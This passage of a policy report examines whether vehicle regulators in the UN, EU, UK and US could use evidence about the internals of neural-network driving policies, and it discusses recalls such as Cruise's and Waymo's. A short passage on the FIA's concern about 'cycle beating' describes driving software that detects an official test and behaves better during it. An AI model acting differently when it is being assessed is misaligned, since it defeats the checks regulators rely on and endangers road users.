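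Sidley reports that under the draft GTR the authority may require demonstrations, audits or additional testing, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's choice of tests. In April 2026 SAE proposed spelling out part of this power. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposed text would let an assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request additional "test evidence" that covers them. This wording would support a request for more driving at wet junctions, but hardly a request for the network's activations there. To obtain activations, an authority would have to rely on its broader powers to demand demonstrations and audits.

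### Tests that the authority chooses

The authority may also run confirmatory tests to check some of the manufacturer's claims itself. Under the January draft of the GTR, these tests take place "at the option of the Contracting Party", meaning the country concerned. The Alliance complains that the draft does not define the scenarios precisely, and it would prefer an audit of the manufacturer's own tests.

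The European Commission proposed an explanation of the corresponding paragraph, 8.3.3.1, in Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test scenarios depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. When choosing them, the assessor may consider the system description, the safety concept and the safety claims. The tests may also take place in simulation if the tools are capable of running them.

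Confirmatory tests produce behavioural evidence, so they cannot verify a mechanistic claim directly. But the assessor can use a mechanistic claim in the safety case to decide what to test. If the manufacturer claims that its car stops because it detects the red light, the assessor can choose junctions with no stopped car ahead, since a stopped car could also make it stop. If the vehicle fails to stop, that is strong evidence against the claim, even if the manufacturer's analysis of the network supports it.

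### Evidence after the sale

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use and report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a feedback loop for regulators. The vehicles must also carry a system that records safety-relevant data. In the January draft, the reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad, since the first could cover a pharmacy visit for a bandage and the second a damaged sensor.

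According to the Alliance, manufacturers must analyse occurrences and determine their root causes in these reports. Internal evidence would be particularly useful here. An engineer who has the camera frames from before a crash and the exact version of the network can rerun the network on those frames and examine its activations, even if the car did not store them. This could help to show whether the policy had detected the other vehicle. Manufacturers do not have to use a particular method, however, and could instead repeat the scene in simulation and vary it until the failure disappears.

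Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the researchers measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are easy to compute, and regulators can compare them across manufacturers without access to their networks. An internal warning sign, such as a weakening pedestrian feature, would have to provide information that these measures don't.

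### Authorisation in the UK

In Great Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs national authorisation as well as type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A designated company is responsible for how the authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

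The Act, like the UN rules, sets a standard for driving and leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations. It does not require evidence about a driving policy's internals, but it gives the authority no reason to refuse to look at such evidence.

### Judgement in place of limits

The new UN rules rely less on pass/fail criteria, which changes what evidence is relevant. Suppose two policies stop in all 200 red-light tests, but one relies on the light and the other mostly on the cars ahead. They are equally good under a rule that only counts successes. In a safety case, however, the tests are much weaker evidence that the second policy will stop at untested junctions. An authority that learned of the difference could demand more tests or a narrower ODD.

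Unfavourable findings become relevant for the same reason. Under a pass/fail rule, a manufacturer that discovers a worrying shortcut in its policy can still rely on having passed the test. In a safety case, the shortcut weakens the argument that test results predict behaviour on the road, so the manufacturer could not honestly leave it out. Companies may therefore hesitate to examine their policies' internals at all, especially as the Alliance already worries that courts could use safety documents against them.

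Relying more on assessors' judgement also creates more room for error. The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth proposed in the draft GTR. The industry would benefit from lighter assessment, but the concern is reasonable. Consumer Reports, by contrast, fears that nobody outside the company will examine the safety case properly and that it will become a "documentation exercise". Internal evidence could make this worse, because assessors may find it harder to challenge a persuasive diagram of a network's features than to reject a car that has failed to brake.

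In October 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The main provisions contain neither requirements nor assessment provisions for internal evidence. An authority that received a sparse-autoencoder analysis would have to decide for itself how to test it and how much weight to give it. Authorities in other countries would normally have to accept the resulting approval. Switzerland asked GRVA whether the regulation's provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries receiving an approved vehicle, and the UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

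If one manufacturer volunteers internal evidence, an authority might also begin to expect it from every other. The Alliance insists that authorities assess each system against the regulation, without being influenced by what they have learned from a competitor's system. If an authority refused an approval solely because the file lacked internal evidence, the manufacturer could fairly object that the rules do not require any. The authority's position would be easier to defend if it found too weak an argument that the test results show how the system will behave on the road, and let the manufacturer decide how to strengthen that argument.

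Authorities and industry can raise such questions of interpretation at a GRVA workshop that first met on 15 October 2026. Changes to the regulation itself will take longer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Japan has already asked the group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

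## What vehicle regulators have said about AI itself

UN vehicle regulators have worked on artificial intelligence since December 2020. They have adopted one non-binding document about it, and its main recommendations concern validation, software updates and data protection. A second document, still in draft, comes closer to addressing the internals of a learned system. It lists "blackbox behaviour" as a risk and gives examples of how manufacturers might manage such risks. Neither document requires evidence about a network's internals for approval.

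### The UN's considerations of 2024

WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* in June 2024. The document defines AI-based systems for vehicles and gives industry-supplied examples of how AI is used. It also relates general AI principles to the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, which combines audits, simulation, track and road tests, and in-service monitoring.

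It recommends that developers consider safety, security, environmental performance and effects on society when they use AI algorithms. It also recommends that they validate and assess AI systems before deployment and respect data protection rules. A software update should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. None of these recommendations is about explainability.

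The recommendation to validate AI systems does not specify a method, so a manufacturer could offer evidence about a policy's internals. The recommendation on updates is less helpful because it refers to certified functions. If retraining made a policy rely more on the car ahead, but the policy still stopped at red lights in every test, the authority would have no obvious reason to reopen the certification.

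The document lost status as it went through the UN. The international carmakers' association, OICA, presented a first version in September 2023, titled *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. That November a UN official suggested making it a mutual resolution under both vehicle treaties, which OICA and SAE International supported. In January 2024 GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, replaced "resolution" in the title with "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough. In March, Canada and the European Commission argued that WP.29 did not need to endorse it yet. By June, "considerations" had replaced "guidance document" in the title. An authority can cite the document in a discussion with a manufacturer, but it could hardly refuse an approval because the manufacturer had ignored it.

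### Why authorities asked for help

When the UK's representative presented the Department for Transport's paper *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), he listed six UN regulations that require a functional safety assessment, including rules on braking, steering and driver assistance. The UN had no framework for assessing AI in these safety-critical systems. An engineer at a technical service who found a neural network in an emergency braking system might therefore have no UN text explaining how to assess it.

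UNECE's *AI* (2025) records a March 2025 proposal by the UK and Germany for a working group, and the debates on it. The two countries proposed the group because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. Approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", and general AI laws might not suit the car industry.

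The complaint was about auditing the development process, a narrower problem than understanding the finished network. An auditor with a good frame of reference would not need to examine the network's weights to check how a company chose its training data, who approved each release and what happened to failed tests, but would need further guidance to judge a sparse autoencoder.

Governments and industry wanted different things from the group. At the November 2024 meeting, the Netherlands cited UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156, on cybersecurity and software updates, as useful precedents for audits. The United States warned that a full regulatory framework would be premature while the technology was still developing, though it supported the new group four months later. OICA wanted the group to adapt general AI laws to vehicles without adding requirements of its own. The EU insisted that the group's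 work should not prejudge whether countries needed binding rules.

WP.29 agreed in March 2025 to set up the group, which first met that August. Its co-chairs come from the UK, Japan and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the working group has produced

The original plan was to write a guidance document on best practice. The terms of reference that WP.29 adopted in March 2026, summarised in UNECE's *AI informal group*, call instead for a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. Sweden's representative supported the change but said that in the longer term someone would have to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI, a problem the UK had raised in 2024.

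The three guiding questions are now where AI is used and with what benefits, what risks it presents, and what practices are emerging for using it and reducing those risks. The answers could help an assessor decide what to ask a manufacturer, but an assessor with an analysis of a network's activations also needs to know how good that analysis must be.

The group's April 2026 draft defined AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", which in practice means trained neural networks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in the same month OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, defined AI as a field of computer science concerned with systems that perform tasks requiring human intelligence. This much broader definition could include decision rules that engineers write by hand. If regulators ever wrote a requirement for opaque systems, the narrower definition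 would apply it to systems that engineers cannot understand simply by reading them.

The April draft also lists end-to-end systems among the uses of AI in driving, along with perception, planning and motion control. A catalogue from the same month lists 23 risks by life-cycle stage, from specification to use on the road. OICA and CLEPA's version lists 14. By May, the draft included black-box behaviour and lack of robustness among the risks of the model and its training. For each risk, it gives example practices from standards, research and regulations.

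Listing black-box behaviour as a risk gives manufacturers a reason to present internal evidence, since they could use it to show that they had reduced the risk. But because the practices are only "illustrative", manufacturers could choose another remedy, such as more testing or a separate braking system that does not depend on the network. An authority would then have to compare very different remedies, since a separate braking system can prevent some collisions without making the network easier to understand, and even a good analysis of the network may not prevent any.

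The UK proposed adding risks that arise from a company's organisation, such as a lack of independence between development and verification. This risk is especially relevant to evidence about a policy's internals, because the researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder also tends to choose which features to study and what to call them. If the same team then reports that the "red light" feature works as intended, nobody has tried hard to prove it wrong.

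The reference document was unfinished when WP.29 met in June 2026. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* asked for more time, and WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. In July the chairs supported redrafting the text to deal with "structural shortcomings", according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a revised version followed in late August. A formal document is due for the June 2027 session. It is unlikely to specify what evidence assessors should accept, because the group's drafting guidance, as reported by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for conceptual language in the risk-management chapter and for "avoiding prescriptive guidance".

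A Dutch paper for the group's October 2026 meeting in Tokyo would move further toward auditing companies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it describes a technology-neutral system that covers the product's whole life and follows existing standards. This would avoid product-specific AI tests and the need to reapprove a vehicle after each model update. A company could still use evidence about a driving policy's internals in its own checks, but the authority might never see the results.

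Another paper on AI in regulated safety systems is stricter about updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it states that these systems do not learn on the road, and that retraining creates a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. The two positions may be compatible, since a company could reassess each new version under procedures that an authority has audited, without applying for a new approval. Much would then depend on whether those procedures could detect a change in how the network reaches its decisions.

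### A statement on AI in the rules for automated driving

In 2024, the secretary of the drafting group told WP.29 that the UN guidelines preceding the automated-driving rules addressed AI in connection with developing an ADS and testing it virtually. The draft Global Technical Regulation then included a statement on the use of AI. OICA and CLEPA asked for clarification of this statement in December 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs records that GRVA amended and approved the draft regulation.

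Given their earlier positions, the two associations may have wanted to stop anyone from reading the statement as imposing separate duties for AI. Manufacturers do not seem to have worried much about the statement afterwards, since none of the American carmakers' objections to the January 2026 draft was about analysing a network.

End-to-end models raised a more practical problem for data recording because they have no perception messages to store. Regulators have to decide what, if anything, to store instead. The European Commission submitted a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of that year's papers.

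### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in many regulated products. These duties mostly do not apply to vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components.

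Those requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, and the Commission can adapt each one to vehicles. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the date on which the high-risk duties begin, but this would not affect the arrangement.

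Even a strict application of the transparency requirement might not produce internal evidence. Developers must make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. For example, a robotaxi operator needs to know in what weather the car must stop running, but it can learn that from a manual. The documentation requirement is more promising because developers must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. This resembles the entry on "ADS logic" in the EU's existing application form and could similarly allow internal evidence.

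Human oversight shows why the Commission has to adapt the requirements. The German carmakers' association, the VDA, warned in *The Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) that continuous human monitoring could complicate the introduction of automated driving. Requiring someone to watch the system would defeat the purpose of a driverless car. The association also wanted to protect trade secrets from transparency demands, an objection that applies directly to any duty to hand over weights or activations.

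*An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) explains that the Act also requires a new conformity assessment whenever a change to a high-risk system, such as an update, may affect its compliance. The Commission does not have to take this duty into account for vehicles, so vehicle law can keep its own rules for updates.

Suppliers want to keep the two bodies of law separate. CLEPA (2025) asks regulators to coordinate so that vehicle makers do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements, and notes that the EU already plays a leading role in the UN talks. The inspection company DEKRA (2025) views the AI Act more favourably and warns that nobody can completely rule out the failure of an AI system. The warning is sound, though DEKRA would probably gain business from stricter inspection.

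The Commission's research centre, the JRC, considers it acceptable to apply the idea of trustworthy AI to automated vehicles as a whole, because they depend so heavily on AI. It treats trustworthiness as a framework of principles and criteria. If later vehicle rules followed this approach, transparency would be one criterion among several, and the Commission would have to decide what a manufacturer must do to satisfy it.

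### The case for explainable driving

The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries, has gone further than the UN regulators. Its *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that authorities ensure AI "remains explainable" and that developers design their systems to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. The report draws on a meeting of experts in January 2023, before much of the recent research on the internals of driving policies.

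The ITF's main reason is that explanations help keep known risks from returning. Suppose a car fails to brake for a cyclist. Engineers can retrain the network until it brakes in that scene, but it may have learned only to brake for the colour of that cyclist's jacket. If they know which computation failed, they can check whether the retraining corrected it. This is a good argument for using internal evidence to investigate a known failure, but it gives less support to a claim that the policy contains no other errors.

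The report takes its definitions of explainability and interpretability from technical standards. Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way people can understand. Interpretability is the ability to assign meanings to a system's elements or features. Evidence can meet either definition and still be weak. A written explanation can be easy to understand but have little effect on the vehicle's path, as in the experiments of Manalu and colleagues. A researcher can also assign the wrong meaning to a feature.

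The ITF report puts safety before every other aim and gives scenario tests a central role in assessing it, so explainability does not replace performance. The report acknowledges that these tests are weak for rare situations, where there is little data, and that manufacturers may fit their systems to scenarios they know in advance. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them. This takes less effort than analysing a network and would catch some of the same shortcuts.

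Crash statistics have limits as well. When the ITF collected its figures, each robotaxi company had driven between one and three million miles, whereas human drivers in the United States had about one fatality per 74 million miles. Fleets have grown since then, but more mileage does not solve another problem. The ITF, citing the researchers Philip Koopman and William Widen, notes that a software update can introduce a fault into every car at once and cause a cluster of similar crashes. Statistics that treat crashes as independent events would not predict such a cluster, and miles driven before the update are poor evidence about the new fault.

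The ITF asks authorities to guarantee a "sufficient" level of explainability, but its recommendations set no threshold. If the more explainable of two policies drives less safely, the ITF's ordering of aims implies that authorities should prefer the safer one. An authority could reasonably ask the safer policy's manufacturer for more explanation, but approving the less safe policy because its reasons are clearer would be hard to defend to anyone it injured.

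### Should the rules single out AI?

Some governments and most of the industry prefer technology-neutral rules, which specify what a vehicle must do, however it is built. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) argues that AI is software and therefore a design feature, and that regulators should not write requirements for design features. This is consistent with the preference for performance requirements in both UN vehicle treaties. CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) argues on practical grounds that existing UN regulations still work for machine learning as vehicles currently use it.

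There are good reasons for this. Software that fails to detect a pedestrian is just as dangerous whether it was written by hand or trained. Rules about particular techniques also go out of date quickly, and a rule that required a certain type of explanation could exclude a safer system that did not produce it. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Canada's representative warned in January 2026 against treating AI regulation as mature. Methods for analysing neural networks are even newer, and a regulation that named sparse autoencoders might be out of date before it took effect.

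The reply is that an authority cannot check every technology in the same way. The JRC argues that vehicle tests must take account of what is specific to AI, including bias in the data and failure to generalise. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that France's expert made a related point at GRVA in September 2022, calling transparency the basis of trust in AI and stressing the importance of being able to check that such systems work properly.

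The same test results support a weaker conclusion about a learned driving policy than about rules written by engineers. Suppose a car brakes correctly for an obstacle at 40 km/h and at 60 km/h. If engineers wrote the braking rule, an assessor can read it and confirm that nothing unusual happens at 50. A learned policy has no such rule to read, so its manufacturer needs more evidence to show that the car brakes correctly, even if the braking requirement is the same.

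Neutral rules can accommodate this by requiring every manufacturer to show why its test results apply to untested situations. One company might submit its code and another a much larger set of tests, perhaps with an analysis of its network. The authority's assessors would have to understand AI to judge the answers, even if the requirement didn't mention it.

The FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring clubs, called the black-box approach critical and asked for technology-neutral minimum requirements. One was that it must be possible to detect illegal "cycle beating", in which AI software recognises an official test and behaves better during it. A learned policy might do this without anyone intending it, for example if its training included many runs on a test track where careful driving scored well. Authorities can make this harder by testing on ordinary roads without warning.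 But if the policy can still detect a test, they should expect good results anyway, so more tests may not reveal cycle beating and they would need some other kind of evidence.

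## What US law and NHTSA practice accept as evidence

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no regulatory approval that evidence about a driving policy's internals could support. Such evidence can still matter when a manufacturer asks for an exemption from a federal safety standard or when NHTSA investigates a possible defect.

### What a manufacturer certifies

The federal standards cover brakes, lamps, controls, crash protection and similar matters. They are designed mainly around vehicles with human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and none yet tests how well an ADS drives. A robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every standard even if its driving policy is bad.

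The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) forbids a manufacturer to issue a certificate if the manufacturer, exercising reasonable care, has reason to know that the certificate is false. Manufacturers keep test results partly to show that they took such care. But an analysis of a driving policy's activations would add nothing to these records, because no standard sets a requirement for the policy.

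NHTSA could not require such an analysis before sale unless Congress changed the law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the agency has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to review and approve vehicles before deployment. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with how NHTSA describes its own role.

### Three conditions for a safety standard

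NHTSA could in principle write a new standard concerning a driving policy's internals. The Safety Act requires every standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms. A standard is practicable if manufacturers can meet it at a reasonable cost with technology that exists or that they can develop in time.

The leading interpretation of "objective" comes from *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 federal appeals court decision. Carmakers had challenged a standard that required cars to protect occupants automatically, for example with airbags. Cars had to keep the forces on a crash-test dummy below certain limits. The court agreed that the government could require technology still under development, but it sent the standard back because the dummy was too loosely specified. Two laboratories could build dummies that both met the specification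 but had necks of different stiffness, and get different readings from the same crash.

The court held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. It must also settle whether the vehicle complies, using instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

Suppose NHTSA required that an ADS's detection of a red light be the main reason it stops there. A laboratory could run the policy on a fixed set of recorded approaches to red lights, ablate the red-light features and count how many planned stops disappear. The standard might require a necessity score of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70 per cent of the stops disappear.

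A laboratory could easily repeat the calculation, because a network's weights do not wear out and the laboratory can use the same frames each time. If the policy uses random noise to generate paths, as GTRS does, the laboratory can reuse the same noise. A crash test is harder to repeat exactly because it destroys the car.

The difficult step is finding the red-light features. If the laboratory uses a sparse autoencoder, this second network is its measuring instrument, as the dummy was in *Chrysler*. Two laboratories may train different autoencoders on the same policy and obtain different features. One might then calculate a necessity of 0.8 and the other 0.6, so that the same car passes at one laboratory and fails at the other. The dummy had the same fault, but here the result also depends on people's opinions about which features to call "red light".

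NHTSA solved the dummy problem by specifying the dummy in much greater detail, and it was then able to use one design for many cars. Each driving policy would need its own autoencoder, because the same activation can mean entirely different things in two networks. NHTSA could prescribe how to train the autoencoder, down to the random starting values, and select features by a fixed rule, such as how well they match labelled frames. This would make the score repeatable but not necessarily correct. A policy that relied entirely on the light could fail the test if its network held a second copy of the information about the light, because the car might still stop after the ablation.

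A standard based on a linear probe would be easier to write. NHTSA could publish labelled frames and require the probe to recognise red lights in unseen drives with, say, 99 per cent accuracy. The Safety Act requires a standard to be objective and to meet the need for safety. This one would be fairly objective, because the result would be a number that needs no interpretation. But it would do little to meet the need for safety, because a probe shows only that the policy's activations contain information about the light, and a car could pass even if its policy didn't use that information to drive.

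The Act also defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance. A car that stops at every red light performs well, whatever happens inside its network. NHTSA could test directly whether a car responds to the light or just follows the car ahead, using one red light on an empty road and another that the car ahead drives through. The test requires a track, a traffic light and a second car, and it works for any design. While such a test is available, NHTSA would struggle to justify a mechanistic standard in court.

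### The planned test of driving competence

NHTSA is planning its first standard for how an ADS drives. The rulemaking, *ADS Performance Assessment* (RIN 2127-AM99), would identify "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks that a system must be able to perform. NHTSA expects to assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable" and that account for how and where a company intends to use the system. The agency also plans to identify metrics that predict and track the safety outcomes associated with each competency.

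The rulemaking is at an early stage. NHTSA scheduled an advance notice for October 2026 to ask for comments before it proposes a rule. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary (Fischer, 2026), reported that the notice was still in preparation in early September, and NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. In a 2020 advance notice, the agency had already asked for comments on a framework that would, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's words, "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of ADS performance. In January 2025 NHTSA still acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist" (quoted by the Alliance).

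Political support is stronger now. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with a standards consortium linked to SAE. The Eno Center for Transportation expects the consortium's standards to influence industry practice and both federal and state regulation (*Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, 2026).

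NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", in an interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

This certainty suits a system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, because a company cannot certify compliance if it depends on how an official will later judge the company's argument. Evidence about a driving policy's internals usually needs such judgement, since somebody has to decide whether the researchers chose the right features and whether the result applies beyond the tested frames. A standard that requires certainty would therefore probably exclude it.

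But manufacturers that know a test in advance can fit their systems to it, as the ITF warned about scenario tests. NHTSA could vary the position of a dummy pedestrian, the lighting and the speed within published limits and still be able to measure each run, but this would not show what the policy does outside those limits.

The planned metrics give companies a limited way to use internal evidence. NHTSA wants some of the metrics to predict safety outcomes, so a company could propose one based on a warning sign inside the driving policy. The company would have to show that the sign predicted failures in many vehicles and after updates.

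In its comments on the UN rules, the Alliance, an industry group, objected that there is no clear way to measure "behavioral competency" objectively, and suggested that regulators might need different methods for different applications. NHTSA will have to address this objection in its own rule, since a competency such as "yields to pedestrians" can be measured objectively only when someone specifies the pedestrian's path, the car's speed and the distance at which the car must react.

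### What commenters wanted from the UN rules

In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR's technical merit, any conflicts with existing US standards, its effects on innovation, and supporting data (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). It did not ask specifically about neural networks or how to examine their internals. NHTSA later extended the deadline to 10 March, according to APTA (2026), the public transport association.

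The Alliance supported the GTR's adoption but opposed copying all of it into US law. It argued that a duty to produce documents, such as a safety case, cannot meet the Safety Act's criteria for a standard, because documents are not vehicle performance. Its most useful suggestion was that NHTSA could instead require the safety case through an ordinary regulation, as it already does for reports and records, and check compliance by reviewing documents and auditing companies.

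The *Chrysler* conditions apply to safety standards, so a separate regulation on safety cases would not need a test that gives every laboratory the same answer. NHTSA could require a manufacturer to explain why its test results apply to untested roads, and the manufacturer could include an analysis of its network. The agency would then examine the argument in an audit, usually after the vehicles were on sale. The Alliance did not propose this use of the regulation, and it would probably resist any duty to disclose a network's details, because it wants NHTSA to limit disclosure to the minimum that a safety assessment needs.

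AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asked for much more oversight. It wants NHTSA to require companies to submit safety case data, and to require approval before deployment and independent third-party review. It also wants companies to publish summaries of their safety cases. If Congress gave NHTSA the necessary powers, these requirements would create the file that US law now lacks.

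Even so, AAMVA did not ask for evidence about internals. It praised the GTR for specifying what an ADS must achieve instead of "sensor configurations or algorithmic approaches". The industry and the state administrators disagree about who should examine the evidence and when, but both want performance requirements.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a House transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes a manufacturer-led safety case for automated trucks instead of a standard written by the federal government. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has similar language for automated vehicles more generally, but the committee left that bill out of its package. A manufacturer-led safety case would let a company include evidence about its driving policy's internals if it found that evidence persuasive. The usefulness of this option would depend on whether anyone outside the company could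 reject the company's argument.

### The new federal guidance

NHTSA can recommend a practice without meeting the criteria for a standard. Its main guidance on automated driving dates from 2017. The agency set out newer principles in its April 2025 AV Framework, and the Department of Transportation extended them to all its agencies in September 2026. Fischer notes that the department's strategy creates no binding obligations.

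The detailed guidance will take longer. In a paper for the UN group on automated driving, dated 9 October 2026, NHTSA said it would publish draft chapters on separate topics and then combine them. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, which include the safety case, behavioural competencies, and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies". Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend the deadline.

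NHTSA could most easily mention internal evidence in the federal policy chapters on the safety case and on validation. It could describe an experiment on a driving policy's internal features as one possible way to support a claim, and explain which controls it would expect, without having to set a pass mark. Companies could ignore the advice, but those that followed it would at least know what the agency considers a careful analysis.

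Other needs may come first. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), the response of city transport departments, concentrates on safe and accessible deployment in urban areas. NHTSA told Congress that its own research includes work on safety assessment methods that would help it oversee vehicles with an ADS. A method for analysing networks could fit that programme, but the agency would have to choose it over more familiar work on tests and simulation.

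### Investigations into defects

NHTSA's strongest powers apply after sale. A vehicle can meet every standard and still contain a safety defect, which the manufacturer must remedy without charge. NHTSA can open an investigation based on complaints, crash reports or its own observations, and can require the manufacturer to provide documents and data.

NHTSA does not have to explain how a defect arises. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about pickup truck wheels that broke in use, a federal appeals court held that the government can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal operation, without identifying the engineering cause. The same reasoning would let NHTSA act against a learned driving policy that repeatedly runs red lights, even if nobody knew why.

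In July 2026, NHTSA acted on evidence of behaviour alone. In a letter to developers of driverless systems, it described a pattern of vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares, smoke or flashing lights. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from the ISO standard on hazards that arise without a fault. NHTSA set no performance standard and named no company, Fischer reports, but it threatened enforcement against developers that did nothing. Fischer also reports that the department's strategy treats a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as a possible sign of a safety defect.

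Internal evidence could help NHTSA decide how far a defect extends. Suppose a robotaxi drives past a flare at night. The policy may have failed to detect the flare, or detected it and planned badly. If a probe that works well on other frames finds no sign of the flare in the activations, investigators have reason to test flares in other places and lighting. If the probe does find it, they should look more closely at how the policy chooses a path near emergency scenes. In both cases the finding guides further tests, which can show whether the defect exists.

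In an information request, NHTSA could ask for such an analysis or for the records of one the company had already done. The agency would not need to know in advance that the method was sound, because investigators can follow weak leads. NHTSA could therefore use evidence about a driving policy's internals much more easily in an investigation than in a safety standard.

The need may grow with end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper for the same UN group lists difficulty finding root causes after accidents and difficulty reproducing behaviour among the concerns about these systems. An engineer who cannot reproduce a failure may have little to work with except the recorded frames and the network's response to them.

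US law gives manufacturers another reason to hesitate to examine their policies' internals. Once a company knows of a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and owners, so a convincing discovery about a policy's internals could oblige it to recall its fleet before anyone crashes. The Alliance has asked that internal safety analyses not be used as admissions in lawsuits. Protecting the analyses this way might encourage companies to examine their networks more thoroughly, but if too broad, the protection could also keep useful evidence from people injured by the vehicles.

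### What a recall has to explain

A manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA after deciding that one exists. The report describes the defect, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. NHTSA's form also has a space for the cause.

This space is easier to fill in for a modular system. In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise could trace the failure to its collision detection subsystem, which had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The manufacturer of an end-to-end model might be able to report only that the software behaved wrongly.

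Two recent Waymo recalls concerned situations that human drivers meet every day. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. According to Claims Journal, it recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

The school bus recall is the more instructive of the two because evidence about the remedy came from outside the company. Waymo attributed the behaviour to its software and had already installed an update when it filed the recall. This explanation placed the problem somewhere in a very large system but did not show why the cars failed to wait. After the update, the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to record violations with cameras on its buses. This simple behavioural evidence was enough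 to show that the update had not ended the problem.

Proving that a remedy works is harder than proving that it has failed. One illegal pass is enough to refute a claim that the cars now always stop, whereas a run of successes only limits how often they fail. If cars meet n buses under comparable conditions and stop for all of them, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

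(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that its vehicles would illegally pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. It can simulate many of them, provided that simulated buses affect the policy as real ones do.

Internal evidence could make these tests more useful. Engineers could rerun the old software on frames from the recorded violations and check whether its activations encoded the flashing lights and the stop arm. They could then change one signal at a time in those frames to see which signals affected the planned path. If the software had relied mainly on the stop arm, they would test buses with a hidden arm and visible lights. After the update, they could repeat the experiment to check that the lights alone now made the car wait.

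A good result would show that the engineers had changed the mechanism they meant to change. It would not give a failure rate or reveal causes outside the driving policy. A car might correctly stop for a bus and then leave because a remote assistant wrongly told it that the lights were off. To identify the cause, the company would need the whole record of the event, including messages to and from the assistant.

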